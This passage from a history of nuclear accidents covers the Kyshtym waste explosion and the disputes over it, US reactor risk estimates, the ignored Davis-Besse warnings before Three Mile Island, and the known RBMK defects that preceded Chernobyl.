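On this basis Soran and Stillman declared themselves in "complete disagreement" with the claim that a waste accident had caused the contamination. Yet a few pages before their conclusion they had described how ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent could have collected in the drying pond and blown up. They wrote that this would be an explosion of nuclear waste, but "a chemical explosion, not a nuclear explosion". Apart from the pond, this resembles what happened to tank 14. In the conclusion they judged it more probable that there had been a series of fairly minor incidents, embellished by rumour and made worse by sloppy practices, than one disastrous accident. The only waste explosion they considered there was a nuclear detonation in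 buried waste, which they dismissed with "Hardly". Their dismissal rebutted the least precise phrase in Medvedev's 1976 article, but Trabalka and colleagues had proposed a chemical explosion instead 18 months earlier.

They also did not explain why the caesium was missing. By their own account, strontium and caesium would have settled together at the bottom of the pond, so dust from it should have contained both.

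Much of what Soran and Stillman described was real, but they used one real disaster to explain away another, the explosion of 1957. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* lists three separate contaminations at Mayak: discharges into the Techa between 1949 and 1956, the 1957 explosion, and dust that blew off the dried bed of Lake Karachay in 1967. The river received more than 2.7 million curies, more than the wind carried away from tank 14.

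Later in 1982, a scientist at Vanderbilt University rejected the acid-rain theory in the journal Nuclear Safety. An editor's note to the article, *Russian Kyshtym incident*, listed five explanations then in circulation, which still included bomb-test fallout.

### The Soviet admission

In June 1989 the Soviet news agency Tass announced that a tank of radioactive waste had exploded in the Urals in 1957. Deseret News' *USSR admits 57 N blast at weapons plant* reported the official account that more than 10,000 people were evacuated, nobody was killed, and the radioactive trail was 65 miles long and five or six miles wide. Those dimensions give an area of at most roughly 1,000 square kilometres, close to the Oak Ridge estimate. Medvedev had written that the area was probably more than 1,000 square miles (about 2,600 square kilometres), and Akleyev and colleagues later mapped 23,000 square kilometres.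 The figures differ partly because they depend on the minimum level of contamination counted.

The evidence for Medvedev's hundreds of deaths is much weaker. Akleyev and colleagues followed the exposed population for decades and attributed 27 of the 1,426 solid cancers in that group to the accident. Deaths from leukaemia over thirty years were no more common than among unexposed people. These studies covered cancer among residents, so they cannot rule out early deaths among workers or soldiers at the site, but they do not support a toll in the hundreds.

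He was more accurate about the slow evacuation. According to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, the authorities evacuated the worst-hit villages within ten days, by which time residents had received an estimated 650 to 1,300 milligrays. A dose at the upper end of that range is enough to cause radiation sickness but is seldom fatal. People in villages 35 to 55 kilometres from the plant waited up to 250 days to be evacuated.

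### Doubting the source and checking the claim

Hill had some reason to be sceptical in November 1976. The article gave no evidence, and it attributed the explosion to nuclear reactions in buried waste, which a nuclear expert could reasonably find implausible. Its author had suffered under the Soviet state and had no reason to describe it favourably. But none of this justified calling the whole event imaginary.

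How far a report should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the source would be to make it if it were true, compared with if it were false. If an embittered exile would tell the same story in either case, his report isn't evidence either way, and the listener should go back to whatever he believed before. The exile's bad motive is no reason to conclude that the event never happened. Nuclear experts should already have believed there was a fair chance of a serious accident, because the Soviets had built their plutonium plants in a hurry and in secret.

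Medvedev's motive as an exile was also less suspicious than it looked. Someone inventing a disaster to damage the Soviet Union would hardly have mentioned it in passing in an article about scientists' politics and then been surprised that it was news. His motive hardly mattered after June 1977, when he published his first analysis of the Soviet papers. The evidence now came from Soviet scientists who had done their best to disguise the accident, and anyone with a good library and a translator could check it.

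People treated Medvedev's report with suspicion when they could have checked it. Hill was better placed than most to ask for a check. Medvedev noted, without comment, that Hill had chaired the session at a 1971 conference in Geneva where Soviet scientists reported one of these strange "experiments" and nobody asked a question.

Medvedev's defenders were suspicious in turn. Patterson thought the nuclear community wanted to avoid embarrassment, and Soran and Stillman's remark about American waste shows that it did have a stake in the answer. But Oak Ridge belonged to that community as much as Los Alamos did, and its scientists largely confirmed the accident. Institutional interest would predict Los Alamos's conclusion but not Oak Ridge's. The difference in method explains more, because Auerbach's group worked from measurements taken in the contaminated area, while Soran and Stillman relied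 mainly on an analogy with Hanford and on informants' stories.

In a later Soviet case, the accuser was even easier to distrust. In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, the city at the northern end of Tumerman's drive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies said that people had inhaled spores released by accident from a military laboratory in the city, a claim they had a strong Cold War incentive to make. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and that livestock had died farther south. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce that pattern, whatever the Americans' motives for the accusation.

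## American reactors: from withheld estimates to Three Mile Island (1957–1979)

While the Soviet government was hiding a nuclear accident, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was deciding how much to tell Americans about the risk of one. Congress had made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the agency kept both roles until 1975. It published its first estimate of the damage a reactor accident might cause, withheld a worse one for eight years, and then publicised a reassuring third estimate with claims that went well beyond what the analysis could support. Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, engineers had also given a much more specific warning, in memos they wrote after a valve stuck open at another plant.

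### Losing the coolant

In the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure flows past thousands of metal tubes packed with uranium fuel and carries away their heat. If a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, the water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. This decay heat starts at about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power and falls to about 1 per cent over the next few hours. In a large reactor, even 1 per cent is nearly 30 megawatts, enough to boil away the remaining water and then melt the fuel.

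Emergency core cooling systems replace water lost from the reactor. High-pressure pumps handle small leaks, and tanks and low-pressure pumps flood the core after a large one. The systems have to work before the zirconium fuel tubes reach about 1,200 °C, because above that temperature zirconium reacts quickly with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat.

Until the mid-1960s, the AEC relied mainly on the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor, to protect the public if the cooling failed. As manufacturers designed larger reactors, the AEC's advisers realised that a molten core might break through the containment. From then on, public safety depended much more on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested on a full-sized reactor.

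### The Brookhaven estimates

In 1957 the government wanted private companies to build reactors, and insurers would cover each one for only $60 million. To help Congress decide what to do, the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate the consequences of a severe accident. The resulting report, WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts about 30 miles from a city of a million people. For the worst case, in which half of the reactor's fission products escaped in unfavourable weather, it estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

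The AEC published these figures. It also reported that experts thought a major release very unlikely, with guesses ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The range was wide because the experts had almost no experience to base their guesses on. Later that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total compensation for an accident at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage.

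The act was due to expire in 1967, so in 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. AEC officials hoped that seven years of progress in safety would produce a less alarming result. But the new reactors were about six times as powerful as the one in WASH-740 and contained correspondingly more radioactive material. Brookhaven's scientists could find no good reason to assume that less of it would escape. They estimated that the worst accident could cause up to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. One working paper compared the possible area of the disaster to the state of Pennsylvania.

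The AEC consulted the nuclear industry, which opposed publication, and never issued a finished report. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. He acknowledged that the theoretical consequences of a major accident would be greater than in 1957 and said that such an accident had become even less likely, but he did not give the new casualty figures. The AEC released the working papers containing those figures in 1973, after opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

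In 1957 the AEC had published its worst case along with its opinion of the odds. The figures described what would happen if every safeguard failed, and readers could easily take them as a forecast. The same risk was an argument for withholding the new figures in 1965, but the difference was that the worst case had become much worse. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act that year without having seen the new figures, although the law's purpose was to decide who would pay for such an accident.

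### The emergency-cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. Most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show what a real reactor would do, but the results contradicted the AEC's expectations. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling and continued to license plants.

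The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), challenged the standards. Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist by training, were its main writers on the subject. Several local disputes over licences raised the same questions, so the AEC combined them into one national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and continued into 1973.

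The challengers had little data of their own. Their strongest evidence came from the internal documents and cross-examination of the AEC's staff and the national laboratories that worked for it. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised before the interim standards came out that nobody could predict the system's performance well enough to justify licensing on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory testified that he had doubts and named colleagues who shared them. The specialists did not claim to know that the cooling would fail. Their doubts were mainly about the computer programs that predicted how water and steam would behave after a break.

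The hearings also showed why the evidence was so thin. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, considered the ordinary water-cooled reactor a mature technology and favoured the breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses. Safety research on the reactors that utilities were buying had suffered as a result. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from him, and he resigned.

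At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted stricter rules, which lowered the permitted temperature of the fuel tubes in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. This was only a partial fix, because the plants kept running and the calculations still hadn't been tested on a real reactor. The first large-break test with nuclear fuel was run in Idaho in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The critics had been right that the AEC overstated its certainty, but this test suggested that the cooling would work better than they feared.

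Almost everyone in the hearings argued about the sudden break of a very large pipe. The AEC had chosen this as the accident a plant must be designed to survive, because it assumed that a plant able to cope with a large break could cope with a small one. That assumption holds for the pumps, but a large break happens too fast for anyone to intervene, whereas a small one unfolds over hours, so operators have time to intervene and may misunderstand what is happening.

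### The Rasmussen study

By 1972 the AEC wanted to estimate how likely a severe accident was, as well as how bad it would be. It engaged Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. The draft appeared in August 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation when Congress broke up the AEC, published the final version in October 1975.

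The study was the first large probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. This method estimates the frequency of an accident that has hardly ever happened by combining the frequencies of smaller, more common failures. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a leak, and branches at each safety system that should respond, according to whether it works. Each path ends with the core either safe or melting. The probabilities at a branch come from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of one system and works backwards through everything that could cause it, such as a pump that will not start, a valve left shut, or an operator's mistake.

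Suppose a small leak occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and the pumps meant to replace the lost water fail once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years by that path. The analyst repeats this for every path that ends in a melt and adds up the results.

The multiplication is only valid if the analyst allows for failures that share a cause. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together only once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of the failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a fire or the loss of a shared power supply, they will fail together about once in 1,000. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle when the flame set fire to the insulation. The fire burned through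 about 1,600 electrical cables and disabled the emergency cooling of one reactor, including systems meant to back each other up. The operators kept the core covered by improvising with a pump that was not part of the emergency system.

Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a hundred reactors. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They expected most melts to harm few people, because thousands would die only if the containment also failed badly and the wind blew towards a city.

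Few people read the technical volumes. The executive summary compared the risk from a hundred reactors with other dangers, and put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. It also rated a reactor accident that killed a thousand or more people as about as likely as a meteorite killing that many. Supporters of nuclear power repeated this comparison widely. But the charts behind it counted only deaths soon after an accident. Cancers that might appear over the following decades were covered elsewhere in the report, and in the worst accidents they greatly outnumbered the early deaths.

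Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, pressed for an independent review of the study. The NRC appointed a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which reported in September 1978. Lewis's group thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. It could not tell whether the estimated accident frequencies were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It criticized the statistics and the treatment of failures with a shared cause, and called the study "inscrutable" because even experts had trouble following a calculation from beginning to end. It also concluded that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse.

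The NRC responded to a critical review of the Reactor Safety Study with unusual directness. In January 1979 it withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall reactor risk reliable. This left the country without an official estimate of the risk when part of the core at Three Mile Island melted ten weeks later.

### What one melt says about the estimate

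American commercial reactors had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts was 400 ÷ 20,000, or 0.02, which gives about a 2 per cent chance of at least one. At a rate of one in 1,000, the expected number would have been 0.4 and the chance of at least one about 33 per cent, roughly 17 times as high. Anyone who had thought the two rates equally plausible before the accident should therefore have become fairly sure that the study's estimate was too low, although one accident cannot establish the true rate.

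The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, because his team had not analysed a plant of Three Mile Island's design. His study also assumed that a melting core would break through the steel vessel around it, but at Three Mile Island the vessel held.

In 1982 analysts working for the NRC at Oak Ridge used a different method. They reviewed reports of incidents from 1969 to 1979, estimated how close each had come to severe core damage, and calculated a rate of one such accident per about 220 to 590 reactor-years. The industry replied that this estimate was far too high. It was not an independent check on the arithmetic above, because the incidents included Three Mile Island, and a single accident in some 430 reactor-years accounts for a large part of the estimated rate.

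WASH-1400 was right about the kind of accident to expect, which most of the regulators had misjudged. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break the hearings had focused on. Lewis's group said in 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation reflected this finding. It was the study's most useful result, but it had been largely neglected because people were arguing about whether the final number was reassuring.

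### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a disturbance in the water supply to the steam generators raised the pressure in the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should have, but then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose coolant through it. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them off.

The operators had followed their training. They judged how much water the reactor had by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that keeps the rest of the system under pressure. They had learned never to let the tank fill completely, because without a cushion of steam a surge of pressure could damage the pipes. But the valve is at the top of the tank, and when the leak is there, the falling pressure lets water boil elsewhere in the system. The steam pushes water up into the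 tank, so the level rises while the reactor is losing water. At Davis-Besse the operators worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. The reactor had been at only 9 per cent power, and the fuel was unharmed.

Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the reactor and the similar one at Three Mile Island, sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to look into the event. On 1 November he wrote to seven colleagues proposing that the company tell its customers when it was safe to turn off the emergency pumps. The one reply he received defended the Ohio operators because they had done what they had been trained to do, which was true but was also why Kelly had written the memo.

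Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in a memo of 9 February 1978. He wrote that, had the reactor been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He called the matter very serious and proposed an instruction for operators. He revised the instruction a week later after discussing it with colleagues, and then believed the problem was solved.

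The instruction had to go out through the department that dealt with customers, where some people worried that leaving the pumps on would overfill the system. In August the department's manager, Donald Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch, who managed another engineering group, whether it would. Karrasch took the question for a routine matter and never answered in writing. The instruction had still not been sent when the accident happened, thirteen months after Dunn's first memo.

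Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached the same conclusion without knowing about Dunn. The authority was a government-owned utility that had ordered Babcock and Wilcox reactors. Michelson had been studying very small leaks, and in a 1977 paper he observed that the water level in the pressurizer could mislead operators into turning off the pumps. His employer sent the analysis to Babcock and Wilcox in spring 1978, but the company's reply early the next year did not settle the matter. Michelson had also given a copy to Jesse Ebersole, a member of the committee of outside experts that advised the NRC. Ebersole's questions led Sanford Israel of the NRC staff to draft a memo in January 1978 describing the misleading water level. The memo circulated among people who reviewed new designs, but nobody sent it to the operating plants.

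James Creswell, an inspector at the NRC's regional office near Chicago, had become worried about Davis-Besse, including how its operators had responded in September 1977. For more than a year he raised his concerns with the utility, Babcock and Wilcox and his own superiors, without success. He finally went outside the chain of command and met two of the five NRC commissioners, John Ahearne and Peter Bradford, on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

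Barkett and colleagues treat Three Mile Island as a case of structural secrecy. This fits Israel's memo and Michelson's paper well. It fits Dunn's memo less well, because that memo reached managers who could have sent the instruction without needing to understand anything more. They left the question unresolved between departments, each of which could reasonably think another was dealing with it.

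The amoral calculator is the least plausible explanation here, because a company that weighed the costs competently would have acted. The remedy was a short instruction to customers, which would have cost almost nothing and caused some embarrassment over the earlier training. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took fourteen years and cost about $1 billion, and the plant's owners sued Babcock and Wilcox for $4 billion before settling for a small fraction of that.

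Hindsight makes the warning look easier to spot than it was. Utilities sent the NRC thousands of incident reports a year, most of which led to nothing, and Dunn's memo would have looked much less striking if the valve had never stuck again. But he had based it on an actual event, and Babcock and Wilcox only had to decide whether he was right about one instruction.

### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island stands in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped while the reactor was at 97 per cent power. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the control rods shut down the chain reaction. The valve should have closed some seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to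 close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

The emergency pumps started within about two minutes. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and sharply cut the pumps' flow, as the operators in Ohio had done. Their instruments also showed a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. Their procedures told them to close a second valve, behind the first, at such temperatures, but the first valve had been leaking for weeks and they had become used to high readings. This was a clear case of normalization of deviance, and they no longer treated the reading as a warning. Nobody closed the second valve for two hours and 22 minutes, and by then much of the core was uncovered.

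About half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, which engineers discovered only years later, when they got cameras and probes inside the vessel. The containment held almost all of the dangerous material. At least 2.4 million curies of radioactive gas escaped, about as much as the wind carried from Kyshtym as fallout, but nearly all of it was xenon and krypton, which disperse in the air and do not build up in the body. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the release would cause either no cancers or too few to detect.

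The operator, Metropolitan Edison, handled the news badly. According to a United Nations University account of industrial crises, the company released little information in the first hours and days, and one of its officials later explained that he had not mentioned releases of radioactivity because nobody had asked him directly. Some NRC officials sounded equally optimistic while journalists were already reporting that the accident was serious. The same account claims that the company knew of a partial meltdown and a failure of the "primary containment vessel". This is overstated, since the extent of the melting was unknown for years and the vessel did not fail. Metropolitan Edison concealed some of what it knew, but for much of the first day it also misunderstood the state of its reactor.

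### The Kemeny Commission and the industry's response

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published in October 1979, traced the Davis-Besse warning from desk to desk and is the main reason the warning's route is so well known. The commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor malfunction into a severe accident. It blamed these mistakes chiefly on poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. Given these weaknesses, it judged that such an accident had been "eventually inevitable".

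More broadly, the commission criticized people in the industry and the NRC for coming to believe, after years of safe operation, that the plants were safe enough, and for concentrating on equipment and on complying with regulations. It also said that, by WASH-1400's figures, a small leak like this one was likely enough to be expected within 400 reactor-years. This is consistent with the 2 per cent calculated above, because WASH-1400 predicted that valves would stick fairly often but assumed that operators and pumps would prevent a core melt in nearly every case.

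None of the proposed bans on new construction won a majority of the commission. Congress praised the report, and the industry was relieved that it could go on building plants. The commission's proposal to replace the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator also failed, although Carter gave the NRC chairman more power. Soviet nuclear officials blamed the accident on capitalist profit-seeking. *Three Mile Island*, the 2004 history by NRC historian J. Samuel Walker, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of nuclear regulation.

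The NRC suspended new operating licences for about a year and ordered changes in training, control rooms, instruments and emergency planning. It also created an office to analyse reports from operating plants and made Carlyle Michelson its first director. This directly addressed the failure over Davis-Besse by making someone responsible for noticing when a small incident at one plant pointed to a possible accident at another.

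In December 1979, the utilities created a similar body of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, to run it. The institute inspects every plant, grades it against standards higher than the legal minimum, and sends accounts of incidents to the others. The utilities had a strong motive to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could close them all. The institute keeps its grades confidential. Supporters say this makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents the public from checking how a plant is doing.

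American plants later became more reliable, and no other commercial reactor in the country has suffered a core melt. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, though its influence is hard to separate from that of the NRC's new rules. Neither prevented a serious lapse at Davis-Besse itself. Similar reactors had developed cracks, so in 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The agency instead let it run until the following February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

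## Soviet RBMK reactors: known defects before Chernobyl (1975–1986)

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. Losing cooling water could speed up the chain reaction in an RBMK, whereas it weakens the reaction in an American reactor like the one at Three Mile Island. Inserting the RBMK's emergency control rods could also speed up the reaction for a few seconds. Soviet engineers had measured both effects before the accident, and had measured the control-rod effect in the reactor that later exploded.

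The fullest technical record is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7 after the group of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who wrote it. It revises their 1986 report, which relied on what Soviet delegates told a meeting in Vienna. Its longest annex is the 1991 report of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg. He had worked at Chernobyl and may have been inclined to favour its staff over the designers, but the IAEA's advisers accepted most of his findings.

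### Steam and control rods

A chain reaction depends on neutrons, which split uranium atoms much more readily when they move slowly. Most Western reactors use their cooling water to slow neutrons, but the RBMK uses graphite blocks, and its cooling water flows past the fuel in about 1,700 separate tubes. This water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, it absorbs fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing neutrons, so the power rises and more water boils. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids" and this effect a positive void coefficient.

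The danger depends on how much boiling adds to the chain reaction. Well under 1 per cent of a reactor's neutrons, a fraction physicists call β, emerge seconds after the others, and this delay gives people and machines time to control the reactor. If a disturbance adds more than β, the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that boiling would add at most 2β and that a complete loss of water would shut the reactor down. Measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, began in 1973 and showed the effect rising to about 5β as the fuel aged.

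The designers had accepted a large void effect so that fuel could stay in the reactor longer, which made it cheaper to run. In 1976 they decided to use slightly richer fuel and add automatic controls. This only partly fixed the problem, because the effect approached 5β again as the new fuel aged. At high power, hot fuel absorbs more neutrons and largely masks the effect, but nobody had calculated or measured it below half power.

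The second defect was in the control rods. Most of them entered the core from above, with a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the staff raised the rod, which made the rod more effective. But it was shorter than the seven-metre core, so 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite when a rod was fully raised. Inserting a rod fully took 18 seconds, and as it started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

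Rods that were already partly inserted began to absorb neutrons at once, so the defect mattered only when most of the rods were fully raised. The staff tracked this with a figure called the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. According to calculations made after the accident, the emergency system slowed the chain reaction strongly at a margin of about 30 rods. At 15 rods, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds. At seven rods, the system accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds.

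Both defects were worse at low power. After a reduction in power, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, so staff had to raise more control rods to keep the reactor running. This strengthened the void effect and left more rods in the position from which lowering them could at first raise power. The water also entered the core close to boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. Staff could see little of this because their instruments monitored the core poorly at low power and the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the reactivity margin.

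### Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel ruptured in the first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power plant, and radioactive material escaped. The staff had been running the reactor with an operating reactivity margin well below the equivalent of 15 control rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

The experts who investigated the accident seem not to have believed the official explanation. In May 1976 a commission of the ministry responsible for the design called for faster work on how steam affected the chain reaction. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific authority for the RBMK, wanted an additional, faster emergency system. Nobody installed one before 1986, and nobody told operators of other RBMKs the real causes of the accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, later testified that he had not known of earlier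 accidents at RBMKs.

Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy would explain part of this, since one ministry designed the reactors and another ran most of them. But structural secrecy is unintentional, whereas the official explanation here concealed what the investigators had learned. The regulator could not correct that explanation, because until 1984 it was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors.

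Engineers discovered the rod effect in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, the first at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth at Chernobyl. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might increase the reaction, and that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed new rods, a study of the reactor's behaviour in accidents, and in the meantime a limit on how many rods staff could raise fully. Like Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock and Wilcox, the letter identified both a defect and a remedy. The institute was considering half power rather than the 6 per cent at which the Chernobyl reactor later exploded, but its remedies would have helped at either level.

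The design institute did not dispute the finding. On 2 February 1984 it wrote that it intended to let staff fully raise no more than 150 of the rods (Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211) and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. This limit was never added to the operating rules. It was also a poor one, because, as Shteynberg's commission pointed out, a reactor could have complied with it at a margin of three to five rods, although the existing rules required at least 15.

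The IAEA's advisers think that most people involved believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the designers knew of the defects but had not worked out how much damage they could do. Adequate computer models became available only shortly before the accident. Both accounts are close to Vaughan's theory, in which people sincerely think a known fault is tolerable. The amoral calculator theory might explain why the designers put off replacing the rods in every reactor, which would have been expensive, but not why they never told the staff what a low margin did to the emergency system, since a warning would have cost almost nothing.

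### Other warnings

Vladimir Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, may have warned his superiors before the Chernobyl accident, as accounts of it often say, but the letters cited in INSAG-7 date from afterwards. He wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, on 1 May 1986 and to the country's leaders on 9 May. He blamed the design of the core and the rods, not the staff. He identified the cause correctly within five days of the accident, which suggests he already understood the problem but doesn't show that he had told anyone.

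In February 1979 Yuri Andropov, chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service, reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the builders of Chernobyl's second unit were departing from the design, and that this could lead to accidents. His examples included misaligned columns and damaged waterproofing. KGB files that Ukraine's security service released in 2021 also describe a cover-up of a radioactive release at the plant in 1982, and a warning the next year that Chernobyl was one of the country's most dangerous nuclear plants because it lacked safety equipment. Repairing the building faults would not have prevented the 1986 explosion.

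The most prominent public criticism came from Nikolai Dollezhal, whose institute had designed the RBMK. In a 1979 article in the party journal Kommunist, he and the economist Yuri Koryakin argued that the European part of the Soviet Union was running short of suitable land and water for nuclear plants. They also worried about the transport of spent fuel. They proposed grouping future plants in remote areas, which would have put fewer people near the reactors but would not have made the reactors less likely to explode. They did not discuss the void effect, although Dollezhal's institute had reported measurements of it two years earlier.

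### Aleksandrov on capitalist accidents

Aleksandrov was also president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a leading promoter of the RBMK. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, was lecturing at Soviet institutes in the week after the Three Mile Island accident. In the Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov*, written in the mid-1990s, he recalls that the newspaper Izvestia quoted Aleksandrov as saying that such an accident "can only happen in a capitalist country where they put profits ahead of safety". Wilson told his hosts that this was obviously a political statement and that no scientist or engineer should believe it. He also said that attitudes to safety were sloppy throughout Soviet life, and predicted a really bad nuclear accident within a decade unless those attitudes changed.

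Wilson did not give the date of the newspaper, and he published this account after his prediction had come true, so the exact wording on both sides is uncertain. His warning was also too general to identify what needed repair. But he was right that the remark was bad engineering. The Soviet nuclear industry had no shareholders, but it was still under pressure to produce. Its designers had accepted the void effect to save fuel. They had also rejected the usual rapid shutdown for most emergencies, because a plant that supplied much of a region's electricity could not keep going offline. Shteynberg's commission found that bonuses and penalties encouraged plant staff to put production before safety.

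The remark also gave Soviet engineers a reason not to learn from the American accident. The IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons, such as the need to systematically study incidents at operating plants.

### The test

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test of whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after losing its steam. The design institute had proposed this arrangement in 1976, but the fourth reactor went into service in December 1983 without a test of it. Aleksandrov later complained to the magazine Ogonek that neither he nor Dollezhal had known about the experiment, which he called monstrous. That may be true, but the regulations did not require the plant to consult them.

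The staff began to reduce power early on 25 April. In the afternoon the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor ran at half power until late that evening. At 12:28 a.m. on 26 April, the power suddenly fell almost to zero. The staff raised more control rods and got it back to 200 megawatts of heat. The test plan called for at least 700, but they decided to go ahead. A later calculation put the reactivity margin at eight rods.

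At 1:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, but the reactor remained steady for about half a minute. At 1:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that Shteynberg's commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a runaway rise in power. The fuel channels then burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover.

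The IAEA's advisers think the control rods were probably decisive in the Chernobyl accident. They add that a failed pump or a burst channel could have caused much the same accident because of the void effect.

### Delay and exaggeration

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the accident for nearly three days. On 27 April it evacuated the nearly 50,000 people of Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The next morning, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and the Swedish government asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening the news agency Tass confirmed an accident in a few sentences, then issued a dispatch about nuclear accidents in the United States.

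*Chernobyl*, by Shlyakhter and Wilson, describes how secrecy affected people living nearby. Officials stopped private citizens in Belorussia from urging children not to drink milk, on the grounds that this might cause panic. Fresh milk was an important source of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid, and thyroid cancer among children in the contaminated areas later rose sharply. When Wilson asked Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, why the authorities had told the people of Kiev nothing for days, Legasov answered that one should not confuse the public with something one does not yet understand. He seems to have been sincere, but parents needed advice about milk long before anyone understood the explosion.

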